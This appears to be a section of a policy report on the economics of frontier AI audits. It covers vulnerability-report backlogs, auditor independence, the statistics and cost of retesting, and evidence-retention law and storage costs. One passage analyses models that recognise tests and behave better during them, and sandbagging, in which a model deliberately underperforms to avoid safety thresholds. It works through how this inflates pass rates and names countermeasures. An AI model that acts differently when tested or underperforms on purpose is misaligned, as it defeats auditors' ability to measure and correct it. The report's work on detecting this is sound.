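The first bottleneck is checking candidate vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) stated on 8 October that the company had found over 29,000 candidates and manually reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November, it had found roughly 9,000 more but reviewed only about 400 more. Reviewing the 31,590 candidates that no outside firm had reviewed would cost about $20.5 million if each took an expert half a day at $1,300 a day.

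The second bottleneck is repair. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4 percent of the reported flaws had a fix on record. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger grew by 4,613 entries between 8 September and 2 November, while the number of flaws marked fixed rose by only 15. Entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 over the same period.

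The true repair rate is higher than 4 percent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that the 217 are only the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while Anthropic's 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. On that count, maintainers had patched still only 12 percent of the 5,087 reported flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts a flaw as patched if a patch landed after the report, so maintainers may have already been working on some of those fixes before the report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsh tone.

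When findings are sent unchecked, the recipient has to check them. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 published so far, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still awaited assessment, according to VulnCheck. Severity ratings can also mislead people deciding what to repair first. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

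Cornelißen runs a much smaller search for flaws, checking every finding and attaching evidence before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 findings. The projects and flaws differ, so the comparison is not a fair one, but it suggests that a developer may get more repairs from 100 checked findings than from 1,000 unchecked ones. An AI safety auditor who uses automated tests should agree with the developer beforehand on how many findings the developer's staff can handle in a month, and report the most dangerous ones first.

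Software flaws are an imperfect comparison because faults in frontier models are harder to fix. A flaw in a program is usually in particular lines of code, which an engineer can change and test, whereas a harmful tendency in a model may have no single location, and retraining may only make it rarer.

In other respects, frontier developers have an easier task. They choose when to have an audit, have paid engineers, and can update their own service for all customers at once. An open-source maintainer may be a volunteer who never asked for the reports, and users still have to install the patch. Large software companies seem to cope better. Anthropic noted in an early update on Glasswing that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Many of the reports in the ledger are also recent, and Anthropic calls patches a lagging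 indicator. An AI audit budget therefore should not use the 4 percent and 12 percent figures as expected repair rates, but they are a reason to add money for checking and repair when adding money for testing.

### Who may design the fix

An auditor that tells a developer how to fix a fault must judge its own design at the retest. If the fix has failed, the auditor has to admit a mistake to a paying client. Desai raises the same concern about firms that help design the controls they later assess. Developers with a difficult finding will still want to ask the auditor, who already knows the system and has thought about the fault for weeks, because the advice would be quick and probably good.

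Older fields restrict the other services an auditor may provide to a company it audits. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars the auditor of a listed company from designing that company's financial information systems. Under the Digital Services Act, an auditor must not have provided other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to provide them in the 12 months after it. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people observe cooling-off periods when they move between audit and industry roles.

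An auditor still has to be able to explain a fault, and the Illinois Act requires it to give any recommendations it has for improvement. The auditor can reasonably describe what went wrong, show how to reproduce it and state what a fix must achieve, while the developer decides how to achieve it. For example, if the auditor finds that a filter misses harmful requests in uploaded files, it can recommend that the filter cover files as reliably as typed text. If the auditor writes the filter's rules or supplies the training data, someone else should do the retest.

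Certification under AIUC-1 comes close to having advisers test repairs they advised on. The separate accredited auditor is a real protection, but it relies partly on tests by AIUC, whose staff also advised on the repairs. It would be safer for a different team to rerun those tests.

Separation costs money because a second firm has to learn the system. Two consultants who each spend 20 days designing a fix would cost $52,000 at the assumed daily rate, plus the expense of giving them access. Separation also reduces the already small supply of available auditors. If METR designed a monitor for OpenAI under a rule like the European one, it could not audit that monitor for at least a year. A developer can avoid much of this expense by having its own engineers design the fix and paying the auditor only to explain the fault and check the result.

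## Retesting: the statistics and the metered cost of test runs

An auditor may retest for three reasons: to check whether a repair worked, whether it broke something else, or whether last year's conclusion still holds after months of updates. These checks need different tests, so their prices differ widely.

To check a repair, the auditor repeats the cases that failed and adds similar ones. This takes few kinds of test but many runs of each, because a fault that used to appear in one run in ten may now appear in one in a thousand. To check whether the repair caused new faults, which software engineers call regression testing, the auditor reruns a broad selection of older tests, with fewer runs of each. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, retesting it against jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) from earlier testing periods and then launching new automated attacks.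 To renew a conclusion, the auditor may also have to repeat interviews and document reviews.

### How often to test

Brundage and colleagues would match the timing of each check to the speed at which its subject changes.

| Subject | Examples | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Changes slowly | Governance, safety culture, release procedures, security | Every year or half-year |
| Changes in steps | Training runs, releases, incidents | After each event |
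| Changes constantly | Behaviour through the API, settings, how people use the product | Continuously, with automated monitoring |

They also propose "live certification", in which a certificate would name the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covers, and define which changes count as material. After such a change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. Certified organisations in information security and aviation already work under similar rules, but AI systems change far more often.

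Under this plan, a developer that matched OpenAI's recent pace of one release every 75 days would need about five release reviews a year, plus one or two scheduled examinations.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to help show compliance with the AI Act, also combines scheduled checks with checks triggered by events. Signatories run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points they define, for example after a certain amount of training or when more people get access. They do a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and again under listed conditions, but don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. They also review their safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined it.

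The biggest saving is for "similarly safe" models, which can avoid a whole round of outside testing. Signatories normally need independent external evaluators to test a model. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, they can skip this if they show that the model is similarly safe to one that already complies, judged partly by comparable benchmark performance. The exemption is reasonable for a minor update, but a series of negligible changes can add up to a large one, so the comparison should be with the last model that outsiders tested in full. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that signatories need not publish summaries for similarly safe models, so the public may learn least about the updates that no outsider has tested.

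### Why there is no agreed threshold for a material change

Financial auditors also have to decide which errors matter, but they can measure them all in money. Under one common rule of thumb, an error is material if it exceeds 5 percent of pre-tax profit. Brundage and colleagues note that the AI field has no consensus on an equivalent threshold, such as how large a gain in capability should trigger a new certification.

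The size of a change to an AI system is a poor guide to its effect. A developer can retrain a model for weeks and barely alter a particular dangerous ability, or connect an old model to a new tool in an afternoon and make it much more dangerous. Capability scores help only in clear cases. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security evaluation by Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, while its predecessor solved 34. Almost anyone would call that a material change. If the new model had solved 40, the auditor would have to work out whether the six extra challenges represented a new danger, a harmless improvement or luck.

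Finding out whether a change is material can also be expensive. An auditor needs hundreds of runs to detect that a failure rate has risen from 0.2 percent to 1 percent, so the test that shows whether a retest is necessary may cost as much as the retest. The developer pays for every retest and therefore benefits from a high threshold for materiality, while an auditor who charges for each retest benefits from a low one.

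The European code gives examples of material change, such as safeguards becoming less effective, but sets no numerical threshold. The Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes two triggers, one based on capabilities and one on safety benchmarks, and would reserve the most rigorous and costly evaluations for some models. Until a standard exists, the contract can list which changes require retesting. For example, new weights could require a full round of tests, a changed filter could require tests of that safeguard, and a reworded instruction could require a short regression test. A list like this is cruder than a risk threshold, but both sides can tell when a listed change has happened and can price the tests in advance.

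### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an auditor wants to show that a repaired system fails in less than 1 percent of runs, where failing means doing what the repair should prevent. No number of tests can prove that the rate is zero, but a long series without a failure is strong evidence against a high rate.

Let *p* be the true failure rate and assume the runs are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of failure in another. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this is at most 0.05, a system with a failure rate of *p* or more would produce such a clean record no more than one time in 20. The auditor can then reject a failure rate of *p* or more at 95 percent confidence. Solving for *n* gives

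*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small. The table uses an illustrative price of $168 a run.

| Failure rate to reject | Clean runs needed | Cost at $168 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $4,900 |
| 1% | 299 | $50,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $503,000 |

Test runs cost about ten times as much when the limit is ten times as strict. At a limit of 0.1 percent, the runs alone would cost about as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate for a whole AAL-1 audit.

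The right limit on the failure rate depends on how often people will try to make the system fail. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts against a safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. A limit of 1 percent may be acceptable for a coding agent that sometimes forgets to report a missing file, but it is weak for a filter against biological weapons, unless the developer also bans users who keep trying.

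Published tests of long tasks usually have far fewer runs. NIST gave Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, ten attempts at The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. Ten attempts are enough for a useful average, but one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3 to 45 percent. Even if all ten attempts had failed, NIST could have ruled out only success rates of 26 percent or more.

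### Good systems that fail the test

A system that is well within the limit can still fail the test. Suppose its true failure rate is 0.2 percent, one fifth of the 1 percent limit. The chance of 299 clean runs is 0.998²⁹⁹, or about 55 percent. The system would therefore fail about 45 percent of the time, and the developer might then pay for an unnecessary repair.

The auditor can reduce this risk by running more tests and allowing a few failures. Under every plan in the table, a system with a true failure rate of 1 percent has at most a 5 percent chance of passing.

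| Failures allowed | Runs | Cost at $168 a run | Chance that a system with a 0.2% rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | $50,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | $79,000 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | $106,000 | 87% |

Doubling the budget therefore mostly protects the developer from a false alarm. That can be worth the money if a needless repair would cost $26,000 and delay a release, but the developer and auditor must choose the plan before they see any results. An auditor who decides to allow one failure only after seeing it is using a weaker test than the one described in the report.

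Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. AIUC-1 requires technical tests every quarter. If an auditor ran the 299-run test that often, a system with a 0.2 percent failure rate would have only a 9 percent chance of passing all four tests in a year. If the system hasn't changed, the auditor can instead do 75 runs a quarter and judge all 300 together at the end of the year, for the price of a single test. After a material change, the count would have to restart, because runs on the old version don't show how the new one behaves.

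### Bad systems that pass on a later try

Repeated tests also give a bad system more chances to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing each 299-run test. If the developer may take the test four times and report only a passing result, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. With ten tries, it is about 40 percent.

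A developer can pass an audit through repeated retesting without intending to cheat. Suppose the system fails, the engineers make a change that has no effect, and the auditor tests again. After three such repairs the system has had four tries, and if it passes the fourth, everyone may sincerely believe that the last repair worked. The auditor can't tell from a single clean series of runs whether the engineers fixed the fault or the system passed by chance.

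The auditor can compensate for repeated tries by making every test stricter. Keeping the total risk of a false pass at 5 percent over four tries requires 437 clean runs per try instead of 299, which raises the cost of each try from about $50,000 to $73,000. The audit report should also state how many tries the system took to pass, so that readers can judge the result more accurately.

A failed retest costs less than a passed one if the auditor stops at the first failure. Retesting a system that still fails 10 percent of the time takes about ten runs on average and costs about $1,700. At a 1 percent failure rate, it takes about 95 runs on average and costs about $16,000. The developer usually pays the full $50,000 only when the system passes. An auditor who stops early learns little about how often the fault occurs, so the developer may want to pay for more runs if the cause is unclear.

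### Runs that resemble each other

The 299 runs count as 299 only if they are independent. If an auditor sends the same request 299 times, a clean result shows a good deal about that request and almost nothing about others. Runs that use variations of one task are only partly independent.

Survey statisticians have a standard approximation for how many independent runs a set of repeated attempts is equivalent to. It divides the actual number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of attempts per task and *r* is the correlation between attempts at the same task. UK AISI has tested models on 70 short hacking tasks with five attempts at each, or 350 attempts in total. If an auditor used the same design to check a repair and saw no failures, the strength of that evidence would depend on *r*.

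| Correlation between attempts at one task | Useful number of runs | Failure rate the auditor can reject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 117 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 70 | 4.2% |

The auditor therefore usually learns more from a new task than from another attempt at an old one. But someone has to write and check each new task, whereas repeating an old one adds only computing costs.

Some errors affect every run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a misconfiguration in a UK AISI test. More runs can narrow the statistical range, but they don't correct an error in the test environment. The auditor has to inspect the environment, which takes an expert's time.

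### Hidden tests and models that recognise them

An auditor who reports a fault normally shows the developer some of the failed cases so that engineers can find the cause. The engineers may then fix those cases but not similar ones. If the cases end up in the training data, the model may learn the right answers without losing the underlying tendency. The auditor therefore has to hold some cases back for the retest and write new ones for later rounds.

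Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test questions and the model's answers without the auditor's explicit consent. They also suggest planting canary data, such as a unique string of characters, in the test set. If a later model can reproduce the string, someone has probably trained it on the tests. In a secure test environment, the developer's staff can't watch the tests. These measures keep a hidden test set useful for longer, but an expert still has to write it. At the assumed $1,300 for an eight-hour day, 300 new cases that take an hour each would cost about $49,000, about as much as 299 runs at $168 each.

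A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors and developers to look for this kind of problem, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to avoid triggering a safety threshold. Adding runs helps less when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model fails in 1 percent of ordinary uses, but recognises 80 percent of test runs and never fails those. It will fail only 0.2 percent of test runs, which raises its chance of passing the 299-run test from 5 percent to 55 percent.

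The auditor could restore the original standard with 1,497 clean runs, for about $250,000, but would need to know that the model recognised 80 percent of tests to choose that number. If the model recognised every test, no number of runs would be enough. Money is better spent on tests that resemble real use, checking the model's reasoning for signs that it is treating the run as a test, and reviewing records of real use where the contract and privacy law allow it.

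### What one run costs

The $168 figure comes from Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range UK AISI has built. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as having strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

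Constantin gives the time and estimated model usage cost for successful runs. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. With GPT-6 Astra, the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Short tasks cost far less. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) describes a difficult UK AISI task in which GPT-5.5 built a tool for decoding a program. The run took just over ten minutes and cost $1.73. At the high end, Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026) puts the cost of a Claude Mythos Preview run on The Last Ones at about $880. This is much weaker evidence than the other figures because it is Bowley's own rough extrapolation from another model's costs.

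| Test and model | Cost per run | 299 runs | 2,995 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short task, GPT-5.5 | $1.73 | $500 | $5,200 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra (median) | $168 | $50,000 | $503,000 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra (median) | $429 | $128,000 | $1.3 million |
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (Bowley's estimate) | $880 | $263,000 | $2.6 million |

An auditor should use the shortest task that can reveal the fault. If a model gives dangerous advice in its first reply, thousands of runs may cost less than one day of an expert's time. If the fault appears only after an agent has worked for hours, each run takes hours, and showing that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent may be unaffordable.

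The Zero Energy medians could be a misleading guide to retest costs, because they come from runs in which the model reached its goal and could stop. If a repair closes off the model's route, the model may keep trying until it reaches its time or token limit, so a run that passes the retest can cost more than one that fails. If the repair makes the model refuse at once, the run may cost a few cents. A budget also needs the average cost rather than the median, since a few very long runs can raise the total a lot.

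UK AISI explains that a test with too low a token limit underestimates what a model can do, while too high a limit wastes money on tokens that add nothing. When it tested seven models on two cyber ranges, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. An auditor who stops at 10 million tokens instead of 100 million uses up to 90 percent less computing, but may miss a failure that an attacker willing to use more tokens would find.

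One after another, 299 runs of 15.4 hours each would take 192 days. With 50 copies of the range running side by side, they would take about four days, but someone has to set up and maintain the copies, and the $168 doesn't cover the servers.

### The cost of human experts

Staff often cost more than test runs. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. It has not published the team's size, but three people at the assumed rate would cost about $370,000 over that time. The 12 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra used about $2,000 of computing at the median price.

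A range like this is worth building if auditors can use it for several years or share it between clients, but it may not last that long. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". Once models complete a test every time, auditors can still use it to check whether a repair works, but not to tell which model is more capable.

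Someone also has to check the results. At $1,300 a day, the $168 cost of a run would buy about an hour of an expert's time, so labour becomes the larger expense once review takes more than an hour per run. A half-day review of all 299 runs would cost about $194,000. AI agents can do a first reading, and Egler and colleagues' automated audits cost about $1 each. People still have to examine the alerts and a sample of the runs that raised none.

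Auditors sometimes also need people to attempt the task, either for comparison or because experts find attacks that models miss. Bowley estimates that The Last Ones takes a human expert 14 hours at $125 to $190 an hour, or roughly $1,750 to $2,650. In April 2026, he compared this with $2,900 to $3,500 for each complete success by Mythos Preview, which finished the range in only three of ten attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's later costs on a harder range suggest that models are now much cheaper for such work. At Bowley's rates, 299 expert attempts would cost about $520,000 to $795,000, so an auditor would normally buy only a few.

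### Will falling prices make retests cheap?

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. If retests followed that trend, a $50,000 series would cost about $3,900 after one year and $300 after two.

The rate at which costs fall varies with the task and over time. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The cost of a newly reached level of performance initially falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. Earlier estimates also vary. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work by Erol and colleagues that found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

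*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the price of a given quality of AI falls about 70 percent a year. If last year's best model was good enough to sort transcripts, a much cheaper one can probably do the job this year. But the auditor can't choose a cheaper substitute for the model under test, and the list prices of versions that stay on the market change much less. They fall by 14 percent a year in a simple average, and rise by about 11 percent when heavily used versions count for more. A retest of the same model a year later will therefore cost about as much as before, unless the developer charges the auditor less than list price.

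Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, also found a slower decline. The price per token for a given level of capability fell about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but did not fall in the last six months of that period. The data did not establish any decline in the price of a completed task. This doesn't refute the 13-fold figure, because Zhu's data on completed tasks rely on token counts from a single measurement and cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in the Epoch AI data behind that figure.

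Newer models can also use more tokens. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, use substantially more per task than other models. But a newer model sometimes needs less. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released only months after GPT-6 Astra, completed Zero Energy for 61 percent less at the median.

Longer tests could cancel such savings. Suppose that next year an auditor makes each run ten times as long because models can work independently for longer. The 299 runs would cost about $39,000 if prices fell 13-fold, $300,000 if they fell 40 percent, and $500,000 if the auditor retested the same model at an unchanged price. Before signing the year's contract, a developer can narrow that range by timing a few trial runs on the model it plans to release, using the auditor's planned token limit.

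## Evidence retention: legal periods and storage costs

To compare this year's results with last year's, an auditor needs last year's tests and transcripts, and sometimes last year's model. Storing them is cheap, and most of the expense of retention is staff time spent organising the files, protecting them and keeping old systems usable.

### What there is to keep

| Record | Who usually holds it | What someone could check with it later |
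|---|---|---|
| Audit report | Developer and auditor | What the auditor concluded |
| Working papers | Auditor | How the auditor reached the conclusion |
| Prompts and transcripts | Whoever ran the test, often on the developer's machines | Whether the auditor scored the answers correctly |
| System logs | Developer | Which version ran, and when |
| Test code and environments | Auditor or a subcontractor | Whether the test measured what it was meant to |
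| Approvals and decision records | Developer | Who allowed a release, and on what evidence |
| Model version and its settings | Developer | Whether the model still gives the same result |

The model is the hardest item to replace. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines a reproducible evaluation as one that gives consistent results with the same input data, code and test conditions. If a developer keeps the model's weights but not the content filter used in last year's test, anyone who repeats that test will be testing a different system.

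Even with everything in place, a second run will rarely produce the same text, because models generate text partly at random. A system that failed in 3 of 299 runs could easily fail in 1 or 6 of the next 299, even if the system hasn't changed. Reproducing a result therefore means getting a similar failure rate over many runs, which nobody can do from transcripts alone. METR's investigators had this problem at OpenAI, where they could read what the agents had done but could not query the deactivated model that most of them ran on.

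### How long the law requires

The rules differ in who must keep the records and when the retention period starts. Only the Illinois Act and the EU code are specifically about developers of the most capable models.

| Rules | Who keeps it | What they keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Developer | Unredacted audit report | As long as "a frontier model is deployed", plus 5 years |
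| Illinois Act | Developer | Information it redacted from published documents | 5 years, with no stated start |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Technical documentation, quality-management records, declaration of conformity | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | 6 months, with no stated start |
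| EU code of practice | Developer that signs | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| EU code of practice | Developer that signs | Records of serious incidents | 5 years from the record or the incident, whichever is later |
| US public-company audits | Auditor | Working papers and related records | 7 years from the report's release or the end of the audit |
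| CMMC, for US defence contractors | Assessed company | Evidence files | 6 years from the date of its CMMC status |
| CMMC | Assessor | Working papers and assessment records | 6 years, with no stated start |
| California cybersecurity audits | Business and auditor | Documents relevant to the audit | 5 years after the audit is complete |

The Illinois retention period is ambiguous because the General Assembly did not specify which frontier model has to be in use. DLA Piper reads the period as lasting until five years after the developer stops deploying any frontier model. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, refers to "the model's" deployment. Suppose a 2028 audit covers a model that the developer withdraws at the end of 2029. On McDermott's reading, the developer can discard the report at the end of 2034, while on DLA Piper's,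 a developer that still offers frontier models in 2040 would have to keep it until at least 2045. Keeping every audit report indefinitely costs less than an hour of a lawyer's time because the reports take up so little space.

The Act sets no retention period for the auditor's working papers. It exempts them from public-records requests if they reach the state's emergency management agency or the Attorney General, and it lets the developer bar the auditor from copying or retaining confidential material. But the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which normally require a record of the work. The contract needs to specify which papers the auditor may keep and for how long.

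The ten-year rule in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 18* applies to high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. *Article 18* also requires member states to decide how the documents will stay available if a provider goes bankrupt or closes. The six-month minimum for logs comes from the next article, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

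The EU code's ten-year minimum for keeping records applies to the four descriptions listed before it, which cover the model's architecture, how it fits into larger systems, its evaluations and its safeguards. Developers must also keep track of their key safety decisions, but the code gives no period for those records. A cautious developer would keep them for ten years too. The Future of Life Institute summarises the minimum more broadly, as covering detailed records of safety and risk management.

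Two US bodies require auditors of public companies to keep their audit papers for seven years. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors, counts from the release of the audit report (*AS 1215*). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) counts from when the auditor concludes the audit (*Retention of audit and review records*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations). The SEC had first proposed five years, and some firms objected that seven would raise costs with no matching benefit. The SEC replied in *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews* (2003) that most firms would keep everything for the longer of the two periods anyway, so the extra cost should not be significant, which is surely right for storage.

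The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the US defence department's scheme for checking its contractors' security. Its next phase, due on 10 November, would have made outside assessments compulsory for many contractors. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that the department suspended that phase in July 2026 and ordered a review. *CMMC* (Alspach, 2026) reports that self-assessments remain in effect. Companies must also keep the evidence for those for six years.

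California's cybersecurity audits examine how a business protects personal data. They could apply to a frontier developer because it has millions of users, but they don't assess whether its models are dangerous.

### The report and the transcripts behind it

The Illinois retention rule covers audit reports, so a developer could comply with it after deleting every test run the auditor relied on. The EU code requires somewhat more. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, along with any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can later ask for a larger sample, so a developer has reason to keep the remaining records or be able to run the test again.

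Five sample transcripts can show what a test looks like but are too few to check its scoring. If an automated scorer has marked 10 percent of the runs wrongly, five random transcripts have a 41 percent chance of including at least one error, while fifty have a 99.5 percent chance.

The SEC decided that financial auditors need not copy all the client records they examine. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who samples invoices can write down that the sample started with invoice 452 and took every 40th one after it. This works if the client still has the invoices. If an AI auditor records only a list of the sampled logs' numbers, and the developer deletes the logs after six months, the list is useless. The contract should require the developer to keep those logs for as long as the auditor keeps the list.

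Auditors must also keep evidence that contradicts their conclusions. The SEC first proposed that they keep anything that might "cast doubt" on those conclusions. The national association of state accountancy boards backed this because staff of state attorneys general who worked with the boards often complained of receiving only the documents that supported the final report. One accounting firm objected that the wording could include every typing error. The final rule is narrower: it covers information on a significant matter that is inconsistent with the auditor's conclusion, and leaves out most superseded drafts. In an AI audit, the equivalent would be the transcript of a run in which the model behaved badly but the auditor blamed a fault in the test, which is more useful to a later reviewer than transcripts of clean runs.

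### What storage costs

Amazon's long-standing US list price for standard cloud storage is $0.023 per gigabyte per month. The table applies this price to four kinds of file, ignoring volume discounts and price changes.

| Files | Size | Cost per month | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million transcripts of 200 kilobytes | 200 gigabytes | $4.60 | $552 |
| 1 million agent transcripts of 20 megabytes | 20 terabytes | $460 | $55,200 |
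| One model version | 4 terabytes | $92 | $11,040 |
| Activations from one layer for the 200-kilobyte transcripts | 819 terabytes | $18,800 | $2.3 million |

Storing the 1,300 transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation would cost about 60 cents a month if they averaged 20 megabytes each, or roughly five million tokens of text. Analysing them used roughly $400,000 of computing.

The model's size is an assumption, because developers rarely publish it. Two trillion parameters at two bytes each take up four terabytes. A developer that released five such models a year and kept each for ten years would eventually hold 50, and storing them would cost $55,200 a year. Two backup copies of each would triple that. Versions that differ only in their filters or instructions can share one set of weights, so they add almost nothing to the cost. Archive storage costs less than a tenth of the standard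 price, but retrieving files from it can take hours.

Unlike the other evidence, activations are expensive to store. The table's estimate covers only one of Llama 70B's 80 layers, at 8,192 values per token. An auditor with white-box access should normally keep the transcripts and recompute the activations when someone needs them, which is possible only if the developer has kept the model.

### Keeping an old model runnable

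To run a stored model, the developer has to load its weights onto processors. The four-terabyte model would need about 32 processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, they would cost about $2,300 a day, or $841,000 a year if they ran constantly, which is more than 700 times the price of storing the weights. The developer can avoid most of this cost by loading the model only for retests. A two-day test would cost about $4,600.

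The software is harder to preserve. An old model may depend on programs that the developer no longer uses, and an agent test may depend on websites or tools that have changed. Someone has to save a working copy of the whole system, try it from time to time and repair it. If this work takes an engineer ten days a year at the assumed $1,300 a day, it costs $13,000 a year, which is more than the total cost of storing the weights for ten years.

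Developers have promised to keep model weights, which is the cheap part of retention. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It said it still retires models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number. OpenAI made a less formal promise when it retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025. Sam Altman wrote that the company would keep the weights on a special hard drive for future historians.

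Anthropic's commitment helps auditors by removing the risk that the developer deletes a model as soon as customers stop using it. But it does not guarantee that outsiders can run the model, or that the developer will keep the old filters and instructions. An audit contract should therefore cover these settings as well as the weights, and state how quickly the developer must make the model available for a retest. The most important version to keep runnable is the last one that outsiders tested in full, since auditors need to compare later versions with it.

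### Who may open the files, and who could alter them

Retained evidence can be dangerous. An audit of biological risks may leave behind prompts that get past a safeguard, answers that would help someone make a weapon, and private test questions that the auditor wants to reuse. Every extra copy could be stolen, and a ten-year retention period requires ten years of managing passwords, checking who opened what, and removing access when people leave. An auditor should keep the files it needs to support its conclusions, and not keep the rest just because storage is cheap.

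If the developer keeps the evidence, however, it controls the evidence against itself. CMMC partly solves this problem. According to a guide from the DoD CIO, the defence department's chief information officer, assessors leave the evidence with the company they assess. The company computes a hash of each file, a short string that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. It gives the assessor a list of file names and hashes, which goes into a government system, as the regulation in the eCFR requires. An investigator can later recompute the hashes and compare them with the list. The assessor keeps its own working papers under the rules in the eCFR's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*.

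The same arrangement would suit an Illinois audit in which the developer won't let the auditor keep copies. It would also cost little, because a computer that reads 500 megabytes a second can hash a four-terabyte model in a little over two hours. But a matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the file since the company made the list. It can't show that the file was originally genuine or recover a file the developer has lost. Someone other than the developer also has to hold the list.

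Financial auditors rely more on deadlines and a record of changes. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing the report and may not delete anything from it afterwards. Any addition must carry a date, a name and a reason. The limit used to be 45 days. Bramwell's *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* reports that the board shortened it because auditors can assemble electronic papers faster and because a shorter period leaves less opportunity for improper changes. An AI auditor could adopt this rule today, although a team with thousands of transcripts might need more people to meet the deadline.

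The PCAOB standard also requires files detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what the team did and found. An oral explanation alone can't make up for inadequate papers. The lead office is also responsible for papers from other participating firms, which matters because AI audits will often need specialist subcontractors. Downloading 200 gigabytes costs perhaps $20, but finding 12 relevant transcripts among a million could take days if nobody indexed them.

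### When the developer also has to delete

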